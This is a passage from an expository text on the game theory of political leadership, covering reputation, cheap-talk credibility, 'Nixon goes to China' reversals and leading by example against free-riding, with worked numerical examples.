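A silent leader also avoids being tested. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert recommends either a risky action or a safe one. If the principal carries out the risky action, everyone sees whether it worked, while the safe one reveals nothing. The expert wants a reputation for ability, but a leader with an uncertain opportunity is in a similar position. Nobody can blame a leader for passing up a reform that nobody else knew was possible. In *Policy Vagueness and Reputational Concern*, Cheng, Deng and Sun (2025) study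 another option for leaders who care about reputation, which is to give vague instructions that leave subordinates more discretion.

Doubt about a leader's motives may resolve over a long career. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025) proves that, in its model, every officeholder is either replaced or has their type revealed in the long run. This result is little help to citizens responding to a movement's first call, when the leader has no record in office to judge.

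### When self-interested leaders search harder

The formula for â assumes that both kinds of leader are equally likely to know the state. But elsewhere in the 2008 version, Majumdar and Mukand argue that a self-interested leader searches harder because such a leader can gain from more kinds of opportunity. If success is worth L in both feasible states, the self-interested leader discovers the state with probability αpm·L/l. For a congruent leader the probability is αa·pm·L/l, as before. With a = 0.3, the congruent leader is three-tenths as likely as the self-interested leader to discover an opportunity.

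This makes a call weaker evidence of a broad gain. Take 1,000 feasible opportunities, half of them under each kind of leader, and suppose for easy counting that self-interested leaders discover all of theirs. They call 150 times for broad-gain reforms and 350 times for narrow ones. Congruent leaders have 150 broad opportunities but discover only 45. Of 545 calls in all, 195 are for a broad gain, so the belief after a call is 0.36, not 0.46. The corrected formula for equal rewards is

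â = a(λa + 1 − λ) / (λa² + 1 − λ).

At λ = 0.5, the probability of success after a call in the broad-gain state falls from 0.14 to 0.12. The leader's reputation suffers more. A call reduces the probability that the leader is congruent from 0.5 to 0.08, because only 45 of the 545 calls come from congruent leaders. Even after a reform that visibly benefits everyone, this probability recovers only to 45/195, or 0.23, because self-interested leaders discover most of the broad opportunities.

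The correction disappears if self-interested leaders have almost nothing to gain from narrow reforms, because both kinds of leader then search equally hard. Majumdar and Mukand make this assumption in the 2010 version, where they also suggest that congruent leaders may direct more of their search towards broad opportunities. If a congruent leader were twice as likely as a self-interested one to discover a broad opportunity, a call would be stronger evidence of congruence than the original formula implies, and belief at λ = 0.5 would be 0.56. The original formula could therefore err in either direction, depending on which kind of leader knows more, and nothing in the model shows which kind does.

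### Credibility against ambition

A better reputation has two opposite effects on the chance of a broad-gain reform. Citizens are more likely to answer the leader's call, which Majumdar and Mukand name the credibility effect. But the leader is also less likely to be self-interested, and self-interested leaders search more, so calls become rarer. They name this extra search the ambition effect.

Lyndon Johnson is an example of an ambitious leader who achieved reform. As majority leader, he got a civil rights bill through the United States Senate in 1957. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Johnson came to see the bill as a step towards the presidency, and then noticed a possible deal with western senators who wanted a dam at Hells Canyon. Nobody had connected the two issues in the previous ten years. Johnson's case shows that an ambitious politician can find an opportunity with wide benefits,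 but a less ambitious one might also have found it. Johnson was also bargaining with senators, which is easier than mobilising a population.

With equal rewards in both states, the probability that a leader discovers a broad-gain state and reform then succeeds is

P1 = (αL/l)(λa + 1 − λ)(pm)².

The middle term is the ambition effect, which falls from 1 to a as λ rises from 0 to 1. The last term is the credibility effect. Turnout is squared because it raises both the leader's incentive to search and the chance that a call succeeds. The table uses L = 2, l = 1 and a core fixed at 20 per cent. The last two columns use the corrected belief instead of the original one.

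| Reputation (λ) | Belief after a call | Success after a call | P1 | Corrected belief | Corrected P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.3% | 0.30 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.9% | 0.36 | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.0% | 0.49 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 2.4% | 0.61 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 3.4% | 1.00 | 3.4% |

The chance of reform first falls and then rises. To find the turning point, note that λa + 1 − λ is the same as a/â, so P1 is proportional to (pm)²/â. Putting in the solution for turnout and minimising gives

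â = cH / (3(1 − y)pτG).

In the example this is 0.52, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.61. Below that point few uncommitted citizens take part anyway, so the small gain in credibility does not make up for the loss of search. Above it, each improvement in reputation brings in many more people.

The U-shape is deeper with the corrected update. Its low point moves to about λ = 0.80, where reform is 40 per cent less likely than under a leader known to be self-interested. With the original formula, the fall is only 15 per cent. A leader of uncertain motives gives the same chance of reform as the known self-interested leader only when λ reaches 0.88 with the original formula, or 0.98 with the corrected one.

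Kartik and Van Weelden's *Cheap Talk in Elections* reaches a similar conclusion about voters through a different mechanism. Politicians whose motives are uncertain distort policy to protect their reputations, so voters may prefer a candidate who openly disagrees with them (a "known devil") to one whose views are unclear (an "unknown angel").

The effect of a higher λ depends on the parameter values. With the original formula, a higher λ always helps if a is above 0.52, as in the earlier examples, where it was 0.625. If the committed core is larger than 58 per cent of citizens, a higher λ always hurts. Committed followers come whatever they believe about the leader, so in such a movement the loss of search matters more than the gain in trust.

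P1 also leaves out the other reforms a self-interested leader brings about. Such a leader is equally likely to succeed in either feasible state, and with a = 0.3 the narrow-gain state is more than twice as common. Seven in ten successful reforms under a leader known to be self-interested would therefore benefit only the elite, and many participants would have borne the costs.

### Joining as insurance

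This section has so far treated the size of the core as fixed. When citizens instead choose whether to commit, a self-interested leader gives them an extra reason to do so. An uncommitted citizen who answers a false call loses something and gains nothing, while a committed follower loses nothing. Majumdar and Mukand call this the insulation effect.

Under a trusted leader, commitment pays only in the broad-gain state. Under a leader known to be self-interested, it pays in both feasible states, so citizens invest up to the point where

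ky = α·i·τ[c* − c*²/(2cH)].

The corresponding equation for a trusted leader has αa in place of α. If the cutoff and search effort were the same under both leaders, commitment would be twice as valuable under the self-interested leader at a = 0.5. But the cutoff differs, because citizens who expect some calls to be false are less willing to take part.

When a = 0.55 and k = 0.71, with the other numbers as before, a congruent leader can start a movement only if the search cost l is at most 0.91, while a self-interested leader can do so up to l = 1.07. If l = 1, the congruent leader therefore cannot start a movement, but under the self-interested leader there is an equilibrium in which calls succeed with probability 0.48. In that equilibrium, the majority is better off in expectation than under the congruent leader, even though 45 per cent of the calls serve only the elite.

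More generally, a self-interested leader needs less ability than a congruent one if

cH > pτG(1 + a²/(1 + a)).

This condition holds when a is below 0.64 in the example, and for every a if cH is more than 1.5 times pτG. According to the paper, whenever it holds and a movement is possible, the majority's expected welfare is also higher under the self-interested leader. High costs of taking part make the condition easier to meet, because commitment then saves people more.

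The corrected update leaves these results unchanged because they compare a leader known to be congruent with one known to be self-interested, and the two formulas agree in both cases. A more serious problem is that the results depend heavily on the leader's gain from narrow reforms. In the 2010 version, where that gain is close to zero, Majumdar and Mukand replace the condition with cH > pτG(1 + a). The self-interested leader in the example then needs an l of 0.59 or lower, and the congruent leader has the advantage.

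If the committed core cannot exceed 100 per cent of the population, the congruent leader needs less ability than the self-interested leader at every value of a. The new condition appears to favour the self-interested leader when a is below 0.25, but at that point the underlying equation requires a core almost three times the size of the population. So in this example the majority prefers a self-interested leader because of the harder search, not because of insulation alone. Insulation alone would be enough for every a only if the highest cost were more than twice pτG, which means above 9.6 instead of 6.

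Even the more favourable case, with a = 0.55 and l = 1, has an implausible feature, because the whole population commits in the equilibrium where calls succeed with probability 0.48. No real party recruits everyone, and people differ in how much they would lose by joining, so the figure is better read as a sign that the incentives to join can strongly reinforce one another.

Majumdar and Mukand support the insulation effect with accounts of people who joined the Nazi Party in Germany or the Communist Party in the Soviet Union partly out of prudence. These accounts describe a somewhat different motive, because many people who joined a ruling party feared what the regime might do to outsiders. In the model, citizens who stay at home lose nothing from a narrow-gain reform, so commitment protects them only from what they would lose by answering a false call. The 2010 version refers to Machiavelli's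 advice that it is safer for a ruler to be feared than loved, but the model contains no punishment to fear. Adding one would strengthen the incentive to join, but joining would no longer be fully voluntary.

### Media that expose false calls

Elections may help by selecting leaders whose interests are closer to those of the majority, which raises λ. A free press can help even when λ stays the same. Majumdar and Mukand suppose that if a leader calls in the narrow-gain state, the media discover this with probability n and tell the public before anyone acts. Citizens who hear a call that the media have not contradicted then believe that the gain is broad with probability

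â = a / (a + (1 − n)(1 − λ)(1 − a)).

At λ = 0.5, media that expose 80 per cent of false calls raise this belief from 0.46 to 0.81, as much as raising the leader's reputation to 0.9 would without any media. The call's probability of success then rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

Exposure also reduces the self-interested leader's reward from searching, because most narrow opportunities are no longer worth finding. The probability that such a leader discovers the state is

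i = α[a + (1 − a)(1 − n)]pm·L / l.

With n = 0.8, the expression in square brackets falls from 1 to 0.44. Higher turnout partly offsets this, so the probability of discovery falls only from 0.22 to 0.14.

| Share of false calls exposed (n) | Belief after an uncontradicted call | Search by a self-interested leader | Reform in the broad-gain state | Reform in the narrow-gain state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
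| 0 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 2.4% | 0.3% |

(The paper's expression for reform in the broad-gain state omits the weight 1 − λ on self-interested leaders. The table includes it.)

The chance of a broad-gain reform again follows a U-shape, so Majumdar and Mukand conclude that a freer press helps such reforms only where it is already moderately independent. In this example the chance falls from 1.93 to 1.91 per cent as n rises to about 0.2, which is too small a drop to matter, and then increases. Narrow-gain reforms become less likely from the start, so even a weak press is worth having here.

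The media also narrow the gap between the two formulas for belief, because they give self-interested leaders less reason to search harder than congruent ones. With n = 0.8, allowing for the remaining difference in search lowers belief from 0.81 to 0.78, compared with a drop from 0.46 to 0.36 without media.

These gains require media that citizens trust and that never denounce an honest call. A press controlled by the existing elite would have good reason to denounce every call, and citizens would then learn no more from its warnings than from the speeches of a leader who always calls.

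What the media report also matters. In Liu's model, when superiors see only an official's decision whether to reform, every official attempts reform to look congruent, even when the reform is bad, and the superiors learn nothing about them. When superiors also see the results, officials attempt only good reforms. But if superiors see effort as well, and keeping the job is valuable enough, there are equilibria in which every official again attempts reform with the same visible effort, and superiors again learn nothing. Citizens may therefore learn more from reports of who gained from a leader's past reforms than from reports of how energetically the leader campaigned for them.

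## When costless words are believed, and from whom

Even citizens who know exactly what a leader wants cannot always believe what the leader tells them. If the leader shares most of their interests but is somewhat keener on reform, the leader has a reason to exaggerate, and the citizens know it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker in this position can still convey by cheap talk.

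### Why rough claims survive and exact ones do not

In their model, a sender learns the state of the world and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In the usual example, the state t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal t, while the sender wants it to equal t + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual action and the one they wanted. In a reform movement, the sender is the leader, the receiver is the citizens taken as one body, and the action is their level of effort. If the bias is 0.1 and the leader knows that an effort of 0.5 is best for the citizens, the leader wants them to make an effort of 0.6.

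An exact report is not credible. Suppose the state is 0.5 and the leader wants citizens to believe it is 0.6. If citizens took reports at face value, the leader would report 0.6. If they subtracted 0.1 from every report, the leader would report 0.7. Farrell and Rabin point out that the speaker can always add back whatever the listener subtracts. But this argument assumes that messages have exact meanings. If citizens recognise only a few rough messages, the smallest exaggeration available may be too large to tempt the leader.

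Suppose the leader says "a modest effort will do" when the state is below 0.3 and "this needs a great effort" when it is above. Citizens who hear "modest" choose the middle of the lower range, 0.15, and those who hear "great" choose the middle of the upper range, 0.65. In state 0.25 the leader would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the leader tells the truth, even though citizens will do less than the leader wants. In state 0.3 the leader would like 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so 0.3 is the cutoff between the messages. For other values of b, the cutoff is ½ − 2b.

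Without messages, citizens would always choose 0.5, and their average loss would be 0.083. Even two messages reduce that loss to 0.031, and reduce the leader's average loss from 0.093 to 0.041. The leader's loss would be only 0.01 if the leader could be held to the exact truth, so the temptation to exaggerate harms the leader as well as citizens.

The dividing point reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, even a leader who knows that no effort is worthwhile would rather see an effort of 0.5 than none, so the leader would send "great" in every state and the message would convey nothing. An equilibrium with N messages exists if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so smaller biases allow more messages, up to three at b = 0.05 and seven at b = 0.01. Each message covers a range 4b wider than the one below it, so an enthusiast's modest claims are more precise than the grand ones. Kono and Kandori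 (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

### A call that citizens can only obey or ignore

Citizens called on to refuse payment or to march usually have two choices, to act or not. Suppose again that the state t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that acting gives citizens t − tF, so they gain only if t is above tF. The leader wants them to act whenever t is above tL. If citizens obey calls, the leader calls in every state above tL. More elaborate wording gives citizens no further information about the state, because the leader would use whichever words brought people out.

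Citizens who hear the call therefore know only that the state lies between tL and 1. Its average over that range is (1 + tL)/2, so they obey if

(1 + tL)/2 ≥ tF.

Suppose citizens act only if they expect the state to be above tF = 0.6 on average, and the leader calls on them to act whenever it is above tL. Without a call, citizens stay at home because the average state is 0.5. If tL is 0.3, the average state after a call is 0.65, so they obey. If tL is 0.1, the average is 0.55, so they ignore the call, even when the state is 0.95 and everyone would gain from acting. Citizens obey only when tL is above 0.2, because the average state after a call is then above 0.6.

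| Leader's threshold (tL) | Average state after a call | Citizens' response | Cases in which citizens act and lose | Worthwhile reforms missed | Citizens' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | ignore | 0% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | obey | 30% | 0% | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | obey | 0% | 0% | 0.080 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | obey | 0% | 20% | 0.060 |

(The percentages are shares of all cases, including those without a call.)

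Citizens gain on average from obeying the leader with a threshold of 0.3, although they lose by obeying 43 per cent of that leader's calls. The leader with a threshold of 0.1 would gain a great deal from a reputation for calling only in states above 0.2, because citizens would then obey. But this leader would still want to call in state 0.15, and promising restraint in a speech is no harder than saying anything else.

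The condition treats citizens as a single actor, so it leaves out free-riding and doubts about whether others will take part. It also assumes that citizens know tL, whereas in Majumdar and Mukand's model they have to guess at the leader's motives.

### The unlikely advocate

A leader with a threshold of 0.8 is harder to win over to reform than the citizens are. If this leader calls for reform, the state must be above 0.8, so citizens can safely act. This holds even if some states are more likely than others, because citizens gain in every state in which the leader calls for reform.

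Such a leader fails citizens by staying silent. When the state is between 0.6 and 0.8, reform would benefit citizens, but the leader does not call for it and they stay at home. This happens in a fifth of all cases, which is half of those in which reform would benefit them.

Being easier to believe does not make a reluctant leader more useful overall. In this example, citizens' average gain is 0.08 − (tL − tF)²/2 for any leader they obey. Leaders with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.4 give them the same average gain, since the reluctant leader's missed chances hurt them as much as the eager leader's failed attempts. But if citizens' thresholds differ, the reluctant leader's call brings out more of them. It persuades anyone with a threshold up to 0.9, compared with 0.7 for the eager leader's call.

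### When it takes a Nixon to go to China

*When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) uses a similar idea to explain why governments sometimes carry out reforms that their own side has long opposed. Richard Nixon had built his career on anti-communism before he opened relations with communist China as president. Menachem Begin spent ten years opposing the exchange of land for peace, then returned all of Sinai to Egypt.

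A 1995 draft of the paper, by Cukierman and Tommasi, contains a simple version in which a government can put one proposal to a referendum. Policies lie on a line from left to right, with the status quo at 0. The numbers here are illustrative. A left-wing reform would move policy to −2 and a right-wing one to +2. In ordinary times, the median voter, whose vote decides the result, prefers the status quo. There is a 20 per cent chance that circumstances move everyone's preferred policy three units to the right, as when an economic crisis makes market reform more useful to all, and the same chance that they move it three units to the left. Only the government knows the circumstances.

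Suppose a left-wing government always prefers a policy 1.5 units to the left of what the median voter would want if fully informed. In ordinary times it prefers −1.5, so it proposes the left-wing reform, just as it does when circumstances call for a move to the left. It proposes the right-wing reform only when circumstances have moved to the right, because its preferred policy is then +1.5.

In 100 such situations voters see 80 left-wing proposals, of which 20 are needed, and 20 right-wing proposals, all of them needed. They therefore approve every right-wing proposal and reject every left-wing one, including the 20 they would have wanted. A right-wing government faces the reverse problem. In a crisis that calls for market reform, voters would reject its proposal but approve the identical one from a left-wing government. Cukierman and Tommasi conclude that credibility depends on both the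 policymaker and the policy, so the same government can be credible on one reform and not on another.

This advantage can disappear in several ways:

- Circumstances that justify a major change may be too common. If each kind had a probability of 40 per cent instead of 20, two-thirds of the left's left-wing proposals would be needed, and voters would approve them too. The dividing line is one-third.
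- The government's own leaning may be weak. If it wanted to be only 0.5 to the left of the median voter, it would keep the status quo in ordinary times. Voters could then trust its left-wing proposals as well, and an unlikely advocate would have no special advantage.
- The leaning may be too strong. A government that wanted to be 2.5 to the left would prefer the status quo to a right-wing reform even in a crisis, so it would never make the surprising proposal.

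With these numbers, the leaning must be between 1 and 2 units. The most persuasive advocate of a reform is therefore someone who has a clear record of opposing it but could still come to support it.

In the draft's other model, parties compete in an election and voters are also unsure about the governing party's ideology, which shifts with its internal politics. When a left-wing government moves its platform to the right, voters cannot tell whether circumstances have changed or a different faction has become dominant in the party. The move brings the platform closer to the centre, which wins votes, but it also suggests that circumstances favour right-wing policy, which helps the right-wing challenger.

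The first effect is stronger when internal politics vary more than circumstances do. If internal politics account for three-quarters of the variation and the platform is one unit further right than usual, voters move their own preferred policy only half a unit, so the government gains ground on the challenger. If circumstances account for three-quarters, voters move one and a half units and the government loses ground. When internal politics vary more, moderate right-wing policies still come mostly from the right, but extreme ones are more likely to come from the left.

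Moen and Riis (2010), in *Policy Reversal*, found the same phenomenon in a model where a government's choice of policy reveals both its own preferences and the circumstances. They give two reasons. First, a government has better opportunities than its challenger to reveal information. Second, a left-wing government's reputation protects it when it promotes a right-wing policy, while a right-wing government promoting the same policy would risk looking more extreme than voters had thought. Only the second reason applies to the leader of a movement outside government.

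The historical evidence is suggestive. In Argentina, Raúl Alfonsín, a centrist, tried to privatise and stabilise the economy with little success, partly because unions linked to the Peronist party resisted. Carlos Menem, a Peronist, then carried out a much larger market reform without losing electoral support. In Brazil, Fernando Collor de Mello, a centre-right president, promised to liberalise but achieved very little. Cukierman and Tommasi also cite a comparison of 13 countries in which right-wing governments carried out market reform in only three, and two of those governments were military dictatorships that did not need voters' consent.

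These cases fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Menem may have succeeded because Peronist unions were more willing to give way to a Peronist, regardless of what the public had learned from his proposals. Peru's Alberto Fujimori, another example, was popular after inflation fell from 7,650 per cent in 1990 to 57 per cent in 1992, but voters may have been rewarding the result without having believed the proposal. The 13-country count would be stronger evidence if it were compared with the number of left-wing and right-wing governments that attempted reform and failed. Cukierman and Tommasi also acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher, whose ideology favoured privatisation, privatised on a large scale.

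The theory also assumes that a government must carry out what it proposes, so its proposals are not strictly cheap talk. Voters know which policy they will get and doubt only whether they need it. People who join a movement have no such guarantee about what its leader will do after winning.

### Speakers who want others to act whatever happens

In the yes-or-no example, a leader with a threshold of zero would make the call in every state, so citizens would learn nothing from the call. Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, raised the same objection to statements about what the speaker will do, using the example of the two hunters choosing between stag and rabbits.

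Farrell and Rabin distinguish two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to follow through. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" passes the first test, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 from the stag and 8 from rabbits. It fails the second, because a rabbit hunter gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise, and so wants to be believed even when the statement is false. The promise of high effort on a joint project fails both tests.

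They regard a statement that passes both tests as highly credible, and one that is not self-committing as not credible at all. They disagree with Aumann about statements that pass only the first test. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that the other hunter does so is at least seven in eight. A speaker who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of being ignored will therefore hunt rabbits, but will still announce a stag hunt in case it persuades the other hunter. If the speaker is confident of being believed, he will make the same announcement and hunt stag. Both behaviours are consistent with rational choice, so the disagreement is about what people expect of one another.

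Farrell and Rabin support their side with the example of two competing firms. "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" is not self-signalling, since each firm wants the other to cut output whether or not it plans to cut its own. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and they note that experiments generally support this caution. They also object to the idea that listeners might treat all talk as noise, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

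Whether a speaker chooses the message or the move first may also matter. Joseph Farrell had earlier conceded that Aumann's criticism is compelling if the move comes first, but thought it unclear whether it holds if the message does. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this with students and found that pairs reached the better outcome 86 per cent of the time when the message came first, while messages sent after the move had much less effect. Aumann's objection therefore applies best to a leader who has already decided to stay at home.

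### Why benefits for bystanders can destroy a leader's credibility

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, made Aumann's objection exact by adding private information. Two firms each decide whether to invest. If both invest, each earns 100 before costs, and a firm that invests alone earns nothing from its investment. The second firm's cost is known to be 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability four-fifths and 110 with probability one-fifth, and only the first firm knows which. If its cost is 110, it will never invest.

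Without communication nobody invests. Even if the first firm invests whenever its cost is low, the second firm's expected gain from investing is

⅘ × 10 − ⅕ × 90 = −10.

Now suppose that the first firm can announce its cost, and that each firm also receives a spillover x whenever the other invests. If x is −1, the announcement is credible, because a high-cost firm loses 1 if the other invests and so has no reason to pretend its cost is low. Both firms invest when the first announces a low cost, and neither does when it announces a high one.

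If x is +1, the high-cost firm still won't invest, but it gains 1 if the other firm does, so it also claims a low cost. The second firm learns nothing from the announcement, and again nobody invests. The change in x raises each firm's payoff from joint investment from 9 to 11, but it also prevents joint investment from happening.

Baliga and Morris prove a general result for cases in which one side has private information and the listener has only two actions. If the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action, whatever the speaker knows or plans to do, no equilibrium conveys any information. This is because if one message made the listener more likely to take that action than another did, every speaker would send it.

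Suppose the villagers who buy water from the canal owner suspect that their leader has a private debt to the owner and will pay on the day. If the lower price would reach everyone, an indebted leader would still want the others to refuse, so the villagers learn nothing about the debt from the call. If an indebted leader would lose a little from the refusal, perhaps because the owner would then demand repayment, only a leader free of debt would call for a refusal. Baliga and Morris credit V. Bhaskar with the observation that only the spillover to the speaker who will not act matters here. Benefits for everybody else do not harm the leader's credibility.

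Self-signalling is not always enough either. If x is −11, a low-cost first firm would lose 1 even if both firms invested, so it prefers that neither does. It therefore claims a high cost and the second firm stays out, even though the second firm would gain from joint investment if its own spillover were still −1. A leader who is content with the status quo could likewise keep citizens at home by telling them the time is not right.

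The negative result also has exceptions. Communication is sometimes possible when the listener has more than two actions, although Baliga and Morris describe it as very fragile. It is also sometimes possible when both sides can speak. In one of their examples, x is +1 and each firm's cost may be 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities of a half, a third and a sixth. Both firms send one of two messages at the same time. A firm that sends the first message has a 50 per cent chance overall that the other will invest, but it can never be more than 75 per cent sure of this. A firm that sends the second has only a 33 per cent chance overall, but if both firms send it, each is sure that the other will invest. A firm that will never invest itself prefers the first message because it wants the highest overall chance. A firm with a cost of 90 prefers the second because it invests only if it is at least 90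 per cent sure that the other will. A village meeting at which people answer one another may therefore convey information that a speech cannot, although the result depends on the particular numbers.

### Knowledge, common interests and outside forces

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins analysed persuasion from the listener's side. A voter must choose between two options, and a speaker who is free to lie says that one of them is better or worse. The voter is unsure what the speaker wants and what the speaker knows. As Lupia (2004) summarises the result, without an outside force the speaker can persuade the voter only if the voter perceives that the speaker has common interests with them and knows something useful. If either perception is missing, persuasion requires one of three outside forces: a chance of verification, a penalty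 for lying or a costly effort that the voter can observe.

In the yes-or-no example, suppose a leader with a threshold of 0.3 may not know the state. An uninformed leader goes by the average state, 0.5, and calls because it is above 0.3. With tF at 0.6, citizens should then obey only if they think the probability that the leader is informed is at least 74 per cent.

A leader with a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8 doesn't face this requirement. Such a leader would stay silent if uninformed, because 0.5 is below the threshold, so a call proves that the leader knows something. Reluctant leaders can therefore establish both their expertise and their good faith with a single call, while eager leaders have to establish their expertise as well as their good faith.

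The example also shows that "common interests" need only mean that the speaker and the listener want the same thing in the situations where the speaker would make this particular statement. A leader with a threshold of 0.8 still disagrees with citizens on a fifth of all cases, and Nixon disagreed with many supporters of an opening to China about almost everything else. A general resemblance between leader and followers, such as a shared religion or class, is only a rough guide to whether they want the same thing in those situations.

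Outside forces can make up for interests that differ. Lupia and McCubbins give the example of a trial, where jurors tend to believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers can cross-examine them and the law punishes perjury. Even a small penalty may be enough to make citizens believe the leader with a threshold of 0.1, whom they ignored earlier. Suppose success is worth t − 0.1 to this leader, and a call that leads citizens into a loss brings a penalty of 0.2. The leader then no longer calls in states below 0.3, where the penalty exceeds the benefit, so the average state after a call rises to 0.65 and citizens obey. A penalty of 0.1 would be just enough.

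Verification can also make this leader's calls worth obeying, and journalists need to expose only 36 per cent of the false ones before anyone acts. But checking a call in advance is difficult when the facts concern a regime's hidden weaknesses, and a penalty deters only a leader whom citizens can still punish after the attempt has failed.

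## How a vague call can overcome free-riding

Majumdar and Mukand assume that only participants gain. If others can gain too, citizens who know the facts and trust the leader may still free-ride. The leader can then sometimes get more people to contribute by telling them less.

### Why good news alone does not help

Suppose five villagers, one of them the leader, can each spend a week campaigning against the canal owner's price. A week's work costs the person who does it 1 and lowers the price for all five by an amount worth r to each. Only the leader knows r, which is 1.4 if the governor has abandoned the owner, 0.8 if the governor is wavering and 0.1 if the governor firmly backs the owner.

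| Return to each member per contribution (r) | Gain from one's own contribution | Each member's payoff if all five contribute | Who contributes if everyone knows r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.4 | 6 | everyone |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 3 | nobody |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | nobody |

When r is 0.8, each week of work is worth 4 to the group, but the villager who does it gives up more than she gets back. Telling her that r is 0.8 rather than 0.1 gives her good news but doesn't change what she does.

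### Showing the act without the facts

Komai, Stegeman and Hermalin (2007), in *Leadership and Information*, proposed a remedy for free-riding that needs no contracts, coercion or special talent. Only one member has access to the information, and that member's action reveals only part of it to the others. In their model, the group then reaches the first best, the outcome a fully informed planner would choose, even though every member has a reason to free-ride.

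In the village, the leader starts campaigning if r is 1.4 or 0.8 and does nothing if it is 0.1. The other four see only whether the leader has started. If the two better states are equally likely, a follower who sees the leader campaigning expects a return of 1.1 on her own week, so she joins. All five then work whether r is 1.4 or 0.8.

At 0.8, a follower who alone knew the truth would have gained 0.2 by staying at home. But if everybody had known it, nobody would have worked and each follower would have received 0 instead of 3. Over the two better states, villagers average 4.5 each when the leader keeps the facts private and 3 when everyone knows them. So before the leader learns anything, all five would agree to stay uninformed.

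A follower's ignorance of the return r helps only if he can see what the leader does. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) analyses a two-person version in which r is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5. With full information, both contribute only when r is 1.5. If the follower knows neither r nor the leader's choice, he expects a return of 0.75 and never contributes, which is worse than full information. If he sees the leader's choice, the leader contributes at both 0.75 and 1.5, and the follower copies him because seeing a contribution raises his expected return to 1.125.

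In these examples, the leader chooses only whether to contribute. If the leader could choose how much to give, the amount might reveal r exactly. Serra Garcia, van Damme and Potters note a similar difficulty with speech in *Hiding an inconvenient truth*: in the middle state, a leader who can talk has a reason to hide the precise truth.

### When the middle state is too likely

Let q be the probability of the best state once the leader has acted. Followers join if

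1.4q + 0.8(1 − q) ≥ 1,

which means that q must be at least one-third. The arrangement therefore fails once the middle state is more than twice as likely as the best one. If it is three times as likely, the expected return is 0.95.

The result is then worse than full disclosure. Followers cannot always join, because they would lose on average. They cannot always ignore the leader either, because a leader who expected no followers would work only when r was 1.4, and starting work would then prove that r was 1.4. In equilibrium, with the middle state three times as likely, the leader acts in two-thirds of the middle cases and each follower joins only one time in sixteen. Followers join at the same low rate when r is 1.4, although everyone would have joined with full information. A leader who can prove that r is 1.4 should therefore do so in a village like this one.

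### Why the leader must contribute too

The act is believable because the leader has to give something up to do it. If the other four will copy whatever the leader does, starting work at 0.8 brings the leader 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. At 0.1 it brings 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5, so the leader stays at home.

If the leader could call on the others without contributing, a call when the return is 0.1 would bring in four contributions and give the leader a gain of 0.4. The leader would therefore call in every state. Since the three states are equally likely, a follower who heard the call would expect a return of 0.77 and ignore it. Even when the return is 0.8, the leader would prefer to call without contributing, gaining 3.2 from the other four contributions and avoiding the cost of a fifth. *Lying about what you know or about what you do?* examines a two-person game in which the follower cannot see whether the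 informed player contributes. In theory, messages can persuade the follower to contribute while the informed player free-rides.

A leader who cared equally about all five villagers would not make a false call at 0.1, because the group as a whole would lose. But when people choose how much to do, good intentions do not always make words alone believable. In *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) consider people deciding how much to pollute, and an expert who knows how harmful the pollution is and wants the best for the whole group. Each polluter counts only the harm to herself, while the expert counts the harm to everyone, so the expert may want each of them to overestimate the harm.

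In large groups, this temptation can make communication impossible. Under mild conditions, words convey nothing if the average harm a person expects is no more than the group's size times the smallest possible harm. For example, if harm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 9, the average is 5, and communication fails in any group of five or more. Colo and Pommey offer this as a reason why years of scientific reporting have not made people take climate risk seriously enough. This is possible, but people who distrust experts may also doubt their competence or motives.

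### Why large groups are harder to lead this way

A leader followed by a large group gains from acting even when the return r is very low, so followers learn less from the act. Suppose r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.8. In a group of four, the leader acts whenever r is above 0.25. The average return after an act is then 1.025, which is above 1, so the others follow. In a group of ten, the leader acts whenever r is above 0.1. The average return is then only 0.95, so the others should not follow automatically.

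Komai and Stegeman (2010), in *Leadership based on asymmetric information*, found that credibility is more likely to fail in a large organisation and that a leader with a high cost of acting can restore it. In the group of ten, a leader whose week of work costs 3 acts only when r is above 0.3. The average return then rises to 1.05 and the others follow, but the group misses the worthwhile projects with returns between 0.1 and 0.3. *An Economic Theory of Leadership* (2003), a dissertation that developed the same idea, concludes that a group should sometimes promote its less cooperative members, meaning those who are lazy or busy rather than disagreeable.

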